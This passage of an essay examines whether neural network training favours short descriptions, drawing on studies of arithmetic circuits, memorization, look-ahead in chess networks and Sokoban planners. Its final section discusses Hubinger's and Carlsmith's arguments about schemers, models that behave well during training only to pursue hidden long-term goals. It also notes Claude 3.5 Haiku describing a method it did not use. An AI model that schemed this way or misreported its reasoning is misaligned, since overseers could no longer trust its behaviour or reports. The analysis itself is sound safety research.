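This is an algorithm, and with perfectly precise angles it would make no mistakes on the range of numbers that the circles cover. The models carry it out imprecisely, so none of them has an exact algorithm in the sense the objection requires. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

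The two accounts are probably more similar than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that responds when the sum is even as a heuristic, but it could equally be part of the circle with period 2. A bag of heuristics is an algorithm if its rules fit together to give the right answer in every case, and a list of neuron types can't show whether they do.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, shows a clearer mixture of exact and approximate methods. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums and finds that the answer ends in 5, which leaves 95 as the only number that fits both. The combination is right whenever the estimate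 is off by less than five, so an inexact part and an exact part can together give an exact answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw inside it.

The model also used the lookup table outside arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* dates its volumes from about 1960, so a citation of volume 36 should give the year as 1995, and the model used the same entry for 6 and 9 to predict that year. When the researchers substituted the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. However, their method studies a simplified replacement for the model, and they say it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

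Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found still wider reuse in Llama 3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then turns 14 into February, though it could in principle step around a circle of twelve months. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, and they fall into groups that each handle one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

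The step back from a number to a month is less reliable. For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle. Even when it gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum. Subtracting 12 is a very short rule, but the model has not learned to apply it consistently.

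*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the shared circuit "a truly general and reliable algorithm", but stresses that it consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own. "General" seems fair for the addition step, but "reliable" is generous if it means exact, since the tests of plain sums used numbers no larger than 100 and nobody has shown that the circuit would work on numbers of any length.

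These models may not use column addition because they read a number such as 226 as one symbol. To add column by column, they would first have to learn the digits of a thousand separate symbols, which makes the exact method longer for them than for a network that receives one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read single digits might give a different result. The studies also concern what a model does internally before it produces the answer, and a model that writes out its working could carry digits on the page.

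A single adder that handles months, weekdays, hours and sums is the kind of general part Wentworth expected training to favour. But heuristics can also be general in this way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in three Llama models the same heuristic neurons largely keep their roles whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code. Reusing any part saves bits, so reuse is evidence for a preference for short descriptions. It gives no reason to expect the reused part to be an exact algorithm or a search.

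## Memorization and what it shows

Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorized one-digit sums, and language models can also recite famous quotations and name the heads of companies. A critic can cite this memorization as evidence that the pressure toward short descriptions is weak, since a network that favoured them might be expected not to store long lists of particulars. Whether the critic is right depends on what the network has memorized.

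A random seven-digit telephone number takes about 23 bits, and very few such numbers have a shorter description. Under MDL, if the model leaves the number out, each occurrence adds about 23 bits to the description of the data, or about 465 bits for twenty occurrences. Storing the number in the model takes 23 bits once, plus a few more to record whose it is, so an ideal compressor would memorize it. If the number occurred only once, storing it would save nothing.

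Sums are different because a short procedure can replace the table of answers. There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible answers, so a full table at 7.6 bits per answer takes about 76,000 bits. Column addition needs only instructions for carrying and a table of the 100 one-digit sums, which takes about 425 bits. If the instructions take another 600 bits, the procedure is about 75 times shorter than the full table.

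Memorization is compressible if a rule shorter than the stored items would generate them. Only compressible memorization is evidence against description-length pressure, and only when the data are plentiful. With fewer than about 130 sums, a table of the sums would be shorter than the procedure for computing them.

A correct output does not show whether a network stored the answer or computed it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100. A model that later produces all 31 digits may have memorized them or worked them out.

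### Random labels

The best-known experiment on memorization used random labels, which no rule could compress. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels but classified new images at chance level, about 10%. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it classified 86% of new images correctly. On the larger ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. Weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, prevented the fit on CIFAR10 only in AlexNet, an older architecture.

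The CIFAR10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter. Any network that reproduces them all needs roughly that many bits, so the result is little evidence of how strongly training is biased toward the shorter of two networks that fit equally well.

Memorization of random labels counts against the idea that training balances length against fit in the way MDL does. Each random label applies to only one image, so storing it doesn't shorten the total description, but training stored it anyway. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that being a simple class of models cannot explain why networks succeed on new data, because a simple class could not fit random labels. A preference for simplicity would have to affect which network training finds among the many that fit the data, as Valle-Pérez and colleagues and Wentworth propose.

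### Rare cases

Ordinary data also contain labels that a learner cannot predict from the other examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner often has to memorize such labels to be accurate. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles against many backgrounds, and some combinations appear only once in a training set. From a single example, a learner cannot tell whether a combination is moderately rare and will recur, or is an oddity that won't. If many of them are moderately rare, a learner that ignores all the one-off examples will be less accurate.

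Feldman makes the cost exact in a simple model where each case has its own label. If α is the frequency of a case and n the number of training examples, each one-off example that the learner gets wrong adds at least

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

to its expected error. This is the frequency to expect of a case that has turned up exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 possible cases, the i-th most common with a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed their labels would get nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest possible error of about 15%.

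Experiments support this. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, reports that networks memorize outliers and mislabelled images, but also training images that markedly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. Privacy research also supports it. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the result, which prevents the network from memorizing individual labels. In one comparison that Feldman cites, this training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

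So much memorization is useful, and a pressure strong enough to remove it would make networks worse. But useful memorization could still be compressible. Feldman measures memorization by how much more likely the network is to give an example's label when trained with that example than when trained without it. A large difference means that this training procedure could not predict the label from the remaining data. Feldman notes that the true rule may be complex or the label may be noise, but also that a simple rule may exist and be too hard to compute.

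A pseudorandom number generator is an extreme case of a simple rule that is hard to find. Its program is short, but its output looks random to anyone who lacks the starting value. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore measures structure and randomness relative to an observer with limited computing power. By that standard, a network that memorizes the generator's output hasn't missed any structure it could have found. A defender of the compression argument can use this to explain why networks memorize some data that a short rule could generate. But if training misses short rules because they are hard to find, it may miss short search procedures for the same reason.

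### Capacity

Morris and colleagues measured memorization in bits. They compared a trained model's compression of a text with that of a reference model that has learned the general patterns but not the particular training set. Any bits the trained model saves beyond the reference model count as memorization. Random strings have no general patterns, so all the bits the model saves on them are memorization.

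Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained on increasingly large sets of random strings, stored more data as the sets grew, until storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings of 704 bits each. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

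The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 for random labels in its own transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Some of what a network learns by memorizing is also general. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report that transformers trained to memorize many random sequences became quicker at memorizing new ones. The paper concludes that the networks learn reusable storage mechanisms, although the sequences stay incompressible.

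Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. The models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they memorized less and predicted new text better. The researchers mention one possible explanation, that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

These models began to generalize when they ran out of room. This fits one of the reasons given in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that a network of limited size must make the most of its capacity. It fits less well with Wentworth's argument, in which the advantage of compact policies comes from spare parameters, so a network with room to spare should already prefer the general pattern. The evidence is not conclusive, because a small set of texts also gives a learner less to generalize from, and Belrose and Pope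 point to many cases where wider networks generalize better. Still, it suggests that a shortage of capacity produces some of the compression that people attribute to a built-in preference.

A model can reproduce a passage verbatim without having memorized it. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had never seen about as often as passages from their training data, so their successes came from general patterns.

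Ordinary training text contains many duplicates, so more of it is worth storing. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized text into heavily duplicated passages, predictable templates, and passages the model rarely saw. An ideal compressor would store the duplicated passages, as it would a recurring telephone number. Compressible memorization is most likely in templates, but a model that completes a template may have learned the pattern without storing any particular instance of it.

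### Facts that follow from other facts

A researcher can detect compressible memorization by training a network on facts that follow from one another and checking whether it uses the connection. Lu, Li and colleagues did this with a table of real companies in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024). For one group of facts, the model had to give each company's registration number from its name and the name from the number. A control group had as many facts, but its name-to-number and number-to-name facts concerned different companies, so neither set helped with the other.

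After a thousand passes through the data, a model with 41 million parameters remembered about the same share of the facts that came in both directions as of the other facts. If it had used the connection between the two directions, it would have remembered more of the first group. Lu and colleagues found the same when they added the difference between two companies' longitudes to the longitudes themselves. Their models did save capacity when two attributes of one company were closely related, such as its type and its type code.

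These models had more facts than they could hold, yet they still used capacity on facts they could have derived. This compressible memorization can set an upper limit on the pressure to compress in this kind of training. A defender could reply that these rules are short only in code. A program can search its table for a number and read off the name, but a network that maps names to numbers cannot simply run the mapping backwards.

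Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that the result depends heavily on the training method. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of invented facts perfectly. Some sets were random, while others contained symmetric relations (if a is b's sibling, then b is a's) or two-step relations (a mother's parent is a grandparent). An ideal compressor could leave out about half of the symmetric facts and a third of the two-step ones.

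When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier work did, all three kinds of set needed networks of the same width. When they also tuned the weight decay and how the learning rate falls during training, the structured sets fitted into narrower networks than the random ones at every set size from 360 facts up. Each run could make up to 40,000 passes through the data.

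So the failure that Lu and colleagues found is not a fixed property of transformers, and better training can remove at least part of it. This is only limited help to the defender, because Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest network that works, which made capacity as scarce as possible. Their result shows that training can find the shorter description when nothing else fits, but it doesn't show what would happen in a network with plenty of room. Their networks were also tiny by current standards, and the largest model that Lu and colleagues trained had half a billion parameters.

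### Separating memorized text from shared skills

For larger models the evidence is less direct. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to use curvature to separate the weights that a network uses for memorized text from those it uses for many purposes (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). Curvature measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Averaged over many inputs, it is high in directions that many inputs rely on and low in a direction that serves one memorized passage, since moving the weights that way hardly affects the error on other inputs.

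The researchers estimated the curvature in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available language model whose training data are public. In parts of those layers they kept the high-curvature components that made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the others. Exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
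|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The loss in factual recall is compatible with the model being a compressor, since most such facts are arbitrary. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. On the names of company heads it fell by 78% of its original value, while on some of the most common kinds it hardly changed.

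Arithmetic matters more to the objection because it has a short rule. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. If the deleted weights held individual sums, they held memorized data that a short rule could compress. They could also have held heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, or the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, which need precise weights. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which. Testing the edited model on sums that are common and rare in the training text would help, since a stored table should lack the sums that the text lacks.

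They also edited an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned a general rule that covered these images and stored the random labels as exceptions to it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies this combination in theory. The random labels were incompressible, and storing them did not help the classifier label new images, which again suggests that training favors fitting the examples much more strongly than it favors brevity.

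### How much of it is compressible

Researchers have mostly measured memorization of random labels, random strings and arbitrary facts, which can't be compressed. This gives critics little support beyond showing that training does not trade fit for length as MDL would. The clearest case of memorizing compressible data is the derivable facts in small models, but the result there depends on the training settings. The arithmetic in OLMo-2 may be another case. The hand-built counters that training fails to keep are still better evidence for the objection.

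No one seems to have measured what share of a large language model's stored information a shorter rule could generate. Researchers can measure this when they wrote the rule themselves. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses strings from an artificial grammar, and complete knowledge of the grammar saves 14.51 bits on a string. If a model saves more than that on strings from its training set, it must have stored something about those strings. If it also saves much less than 14.51 bits on new strings, it has stored examples without fully learning the grammar. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for natural text, and a large model's own compression of the text is a poor substitute because that model may have missed the same short rules as the model being tested.

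## Universal solvers and what learned search looks like

If only description length counted, a network would need neither stored answers nor heuristics, because a few lines of code can solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The code generates possible answers and checks each one until one passes. Bogosort sorts lists this way. With a different check, the same code would find a way out of a maze or a forced win in chess. Such a program is a universal solver, the second outcome that the objection expects from strong description-length pressure.

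Bogosort's running time makes it useless in practice. A list of ten items has 3,628,800 orderings, so it needs about that many shuffles on average. For twenty items it needs about 2.4 × 10^18, which would take 77 years at a billion shuffles a second.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the 2022 post that brought bogosort into this debate, contrasts how human programmers and gradient descent find programs. Programmers often want the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and care much less about how long it runs. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is fixed in advance, and settles on the best approximation that fits. The post's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications per step, or five billion in total. Even if shuffling and checking a list took a single multiplication, a network this size running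 bogosort would sort fourteen items only about one time in eighteen.

Training would therefore select against bogosort because of its errors, however short it is. Description-length pressure, as defined earlier, only affects which network is selected among those that fit the data about equally well, so the absence of brute-force solvers is no evidence against it. Their absence does refute the cruder claim that Kolmogorov complexity alone predicts what training will find.

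The post then applies the same budget to search. Each candidate a network evaluates uses computation and memory that a better heuristic could have used.

### When a solver is shorter

On a small task, a general solver may also be longer than its rivals. Hubinger and colleagues imagined that training on a single maze might produce a procedure that solves all mazes. Suppose the path-finding program takes S bits and training contains k mazes, each with n two-way forks along the right route. A list of the routes takes k · n bits, so the solver is shorter when

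k · n > S.

At the earlier estimate of 2,400 bits, the solver is eighty times as long as one route of 30 forks. It is the same length as a list of routes for 80 mazes of 30 forks, 24 mazes of 100 forks, or one maze of 2,400 forks. If a network needs 6,000 bits to do what the program does in 2,400, the lengths match at 200 mazes of 30 forks. The list also has to record which route belongs to which maze. If that takes ten bits a maze, the program matches the list at 60 mazes of 30 forks instead of 80.

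Heuristics change the result more. Take a rule such as "turn towards the exit", which costs H bits and picks the right turn at a fraction p of the forks. Recording the exceptions costs on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per fork, which is 0.47 when p is 0.9. If the rule takes 400 bits, and the cost of recognizing mazes is left out, the list of routes is shortest for up to 25 mazes of 30 forks. From 26 to 142 mazes the heuristic with its exceptions is shortest, and only from 143 does the solver win. A rule that is right at 99% of forks holds out until there are 826 mazes. These are invented figures, but they put a size on the gap between beating a lookup table and beating a good heuristic.

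A similar calculation applies to solvers that cover several kinds of problem. Suppose each kind needs a specialised solver of 2,400 bits, while a general routine takes 20,000 bits plus 400 to describe each kind. The general routine saves 2,000 bits per kind, so it is shorter overall only when there are more than ten kinds. The 2022 post's author had at first agreed with Wentworth on a condition of this sort, expecting search to emerge only from training on a very large number of tasks.

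The best evidence of learned search so far comes from networks that were each trained on one game. Even strong description-length pressure would not produce a universal solver in such a network unless that solver were shorter than a solver for the one game and fast enough to play it. The absence of a universal solver from a chess network is therefore much weaker evidence about that pressure than the missing letter-counters are.

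### The dispute over the word

Wentworth answers the running-time problem by arguing that efficient search does little enumeration. In the comments under the post, he called listing actions and evaluating their consequences one very inefficient method among many. He said that people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The post's author agreed about people but concluded that someone who considers a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching. The author's extreme case was Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly, without trying any candidates.

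Another participant objected that Wentworth's definition seemed to include every way of solving a problem, even a lookup table. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. In the discussion a few days earlier, he had suggested dropping the word "search". He expected a goal-independent routine, probably just one, that could use caches and heuristics. His opponent answered that this was roughly what the "spread" of situation-specific computations had meant.

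The bogosort example doesn't apply to the broad sense, which allows any amount of efficiency. But if the routine may consist largely of caches and heuristics, finding them inside a network cannot be evidence that the network lacks such a routine.

One testable claim remains, that the routine accepts new goals. If a network has learned to reach various squares of a maze and a researcher names a square that was never a goal in training, a goal-independent routine should still find the way, whereas a collection of habits tied to the old goals should fail. How much this test can establish depends on the range of goals. Wentworth expects only that a network will handle a fairly arbitrary problem *from its training environment* reasonably well. This doesn't require a universal solver, so the absence of universal solvers does not refute it. But if the range is narrowed to getting between any two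 points in a maze, the claim contradicts little that a critic believes.

Evidence of search in the narrow sense would therefore be several candidate plans inside a network and some comparison between them, while evidence of search in the broad sense would be a single procedure inside the network that works for many goals.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

People in the 2022 discussion also disagreed about whether a real network, AlphaZero's policy network, searches by itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, combines a hand-written tree search with this network, which suggests moves. One participant was sure that the network does its own search. The post's author expected that it does not, but was less certain than usual because training makes the network imitate the results of the tree search.

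In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a network of the same type from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's tree search and kept its policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without tree search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

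To find positions where simple heuristics would probably fail, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the ones that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not, about 22,500 in all. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only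 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this single link between squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could travel between, and seem to help compute what a piece would do after it arrived. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

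This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles. It is weaker evidence about ordinary positions, because the researchers selected puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. They also followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares different lines, as search in the narrow sense requires.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela favored two lines almost equally. Disturbing the activations on the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network weighs both lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe was much less accurate for the seventh.

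The network uses different parts to look ahead in different types of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and more if the line ends in checkmate. A different head seems more active in longer lines without checkmate. For two other patterns of moves, disabling any one head made little difference. Within a pattern, though, the network appears to handle moves three to five much as it handles moves one to three, so it reuses parts along a line of play. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and left for future work tests with slightly altered rules, which would help show how far the procedure extends beyond the chess it was trained on.

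Leela can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer yielded the winning move but the final output did not. About 46% of these end in checkmate. The puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described, with somewhat smaller effects.

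The right move was a sacrifice or led to one in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced it with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. When they altered its activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

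The training objective does not explain the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that supplies the policy network's training targets, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the right move. These positions had probably never occurred in training, and the network applied a general preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. If a single search procedure controlled Leela's output, that preference could not override a mate the procedure had found, so look-ahead is one of several influences on this network's output.

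Chess should be a favourable test case for Wentworth's argument. A tree search produces the training targets, so a good compression of them would be a tree search with an evaluation function. But the trained networks seem to do something closer to look-ahead of limited depth, specialised by type of position and mixed with heuristics. Their fixed number of layers may be enough to explain this, but if so, the same constraint would limit search in any other network that has to answer in one pass.

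### Planners for Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries its memory from one move to the next. It learns from rewards by trial and error, without a built-in model of how actions change the board.

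In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, whose median solution has 30 steps. At two bits for each choice among four directions, storing the solutions would take about 54 million bits. If the network could hold 3.6 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured in transformers, it could store less than a tenth of that. A solver of a million bits would be shorter than the solutions to 17,000 levels. The compression argument and the shortage of capacity therefore both predict that the network would learn a general method.

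In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to plan, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. They trained probes on the activations at each square to read the network's prediction of whether it would push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the readings formed paths from boxes to targets. As the network computed, it extended several paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropped a promising route that was blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search. They could also steer the agent by editing the plans in its activations.

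Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes in 2024 and could predict over 90% of box movements fifty steps in advance. They also found that early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. It loses reward by doing this but gets more time to plan, and its plan improves faster during these detours than at other times. Versions of the network that lost less reward by standing still stood still instead.

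Their definition of search was close to the narrow one, except that the candidates could be partial plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and extra thinking time did not help more on levels where A* examines more positions.

Members of the same group changed their view after tracing the mechanism in the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, store the plan directly. Erasing the memory in those channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

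1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and target as the start of a path.
2. Small sets of weights extend each path square by square, straight ahead if possible and round a corner if not.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path until the dead end disappears.
4. If two paths lead away from one box in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

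The 2025 paper presents this network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The claim has a good basis, since the network forms competing partial plans, ranks them by some quantity and selects between them. But the ranking is crude. Training penalizes the agent 0.1 for every step, yet the path activations do not represent length. Short paths usually win because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The preference for short paths is therefore partly a side effect of timing, whereas a textbook search would include it in the objective.

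The planner generalizes within Sokoban, but only partly. Its usual output stage works only on 10 × 10 boards, the size used in training. When the researchers replaced this stage in 2024, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. On long zig-zag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 × 15 but none that were 16 × 16 or larger, however much computing time it had. In 2025 they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent could then solve a 40 × 40 level.

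That adjustment suggests that the network had learned a rule that works at any distance, but with weights tuned to the distances that occurred in training. The trained LSTM that began to miscount at 73 letters had the same defect. The planner is therefore not an exact algorithm even for Sokoban, whereas a page of ordinary code could solve a level of any size, given enough time.

It has no obvious use outside the game. It can plan for any arrangement of boxes, walls and targets, which is in one sense a large class of goals. But the weights that extend a path encode how a push moves a box on a grid, and the researchers found nothing that would accept a different kind of problem. A defender of the broad sense can count this as a routine for arbitrary problems from the training environment, but it is much less general than the routine that plans a trip to the grocery store.

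Much of the compression also comes from the design of DRC, which applies the same small sets of weights to every square and the same layers at every step. A rule for extending a path by one square therefore automatically works everywhere and can repeat. Hubinger and colleagues had cited this kind of weight sharing as a reason to expect compressed policies. The volume effect that Wentworth relies on may also have contributed, but these experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the design.

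### Graph search in transformers

An ordinary transformer does not reuse its layers in this way, so a search that repeats a step ten times in a single pass needs ten layers, each with its own weights. Problems on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, illustrate the difference. A program that decides whether a path leads from one point to another needs only a dozen lines of code.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn this task if the training examples have the right distribution. The researchers traced the computation in a trained model and found that it merges paths. Merging suits a network with few layers. If each layer joins known paths end to end, the longest path can double with each layer, so ten layers could cover 1,024 links. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work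 that also concludes that the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically.

Finding a solution through training nevertheless became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better. The models still struggled on larger graphs when they could write out intermediate steps. The lack of improvement with model size fits poorly with the argument from volume, which implies that a compact search procedure should, if anything, be easier to find in a larger network. The paper leaves open whether much larger models or a different training procedure could succeed.

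A defender could again reply that the procedure is short only in code, since a network would have to track the paths of many points at once, and the weights for this may take a long description. But here the procedure is itself a search, so a defender who gives this reply concedes that search may not be compact in a network.

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, the links appear as separate training examples rather than in the prompt, so the network must store the graph as well as search it. Success depends on the type of graph. A correct search procedure would work equally well on any graph whose links the network had stored. The uneven results suggest that the networks exploit regularities of particular graphs, although failing to store some links could produce the same pattern.

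## Minimal goals

A network that searches must score its candidates against an objective, and describing the objective takes bits too. If training favours short procedures, it should also favour short goals. According to the objection, strong pressure towards short descriptions should therefore produce minimal goals, the shortest ones compatible with good performance in training.

Which goals are compatible with good performance in training depends on what the network can do. An agent that acts directly on its goal does well in training only if the goal leads it to the reward. A schemer, which behaves well in training only to serve other ends, could have almost any long-term goal. The theoretical argument is mostly about schemers, while the experiments described below used small game-playing agents that could not scheme.

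### From gold coins to hydrogen

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, makes a detailed case for simple goals. He treats a model as an objective, an optimization procedure, and a world model, which represents how things work. He assumes training is so varied that every successful model has to understand what its designers want. These models then need much the same world model and optimization procedure, so only their objectives make some longer than others.

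A model that directly values what its designers want must contain a full specification of what they want. A model that defers to its designers needs only a pointer, such as "do what this person intends", though the pointer must pick out the right thing in every case. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term objective, perhaps paperclips or gold coins, and can work out from its world model how to behave in training. As the designers' objective gets more complicated, the descriptions of the first two models get longer but the schemer's does not, so eventually the schemer's is the shortest.

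Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower, since they need extra steps to reason about training, but he expects speed to matter less than simplicity. He does not claim that real models divide neatly into three parts, and he says it is unclear how many bits separate schemers from other models. He thinks fairly modest changes to training might close a gap of 10 bits, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamental redesign.

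In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith points out where this reasoning leads:

1. Training selects very hard for simple goals.
2. Schemers can have simpler goals than other models, so this selection favours schemers.
3. The path that training takes makes no difference to the final model.
4. So training should produce a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal, perhaps the simplest possible, whatever the training was about.

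Suppose that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed picture of the world. Training on gold coins should then produce a model that maximizes hydrogen, even if hydrogen played no part in the training. Carlsmith, who chose hydrogen only as an illustration, doubts this conclusion, partly because he doubts that the path training takes is irrelevant. He observes that in common stories about schemers, the model's goal is still connected to its training. For example, a model trained to get gold coins ends up valuing gold things, or its own curiosity, for all time.

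A defender might restore the link by supposing that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the model to pursue. People, for example, seem to find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered more to their ancestors. But the designers' goal and reward itself also matter in training, so, as Carlsmith notes, the same supposition makes those goals simpler too, and schemers lose some of their advantage.

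His doubt is an intuition about what training would do, and no experiment supports it directly. He gives one reason why a preference for simplicity might apply less to goals than to beliefs. If training favours simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, a model with simple beliefs will usually predict better. But there are no true goals for a simple goal to match. A defender could then accept strong pressure towards simplicity in a model's beliefs, and perhaps in its planning, without expecting minimal goals.

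### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith also tries to estimate what a model would save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes about a million parameters at most. A schemer that did not need the concept of honesty would save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

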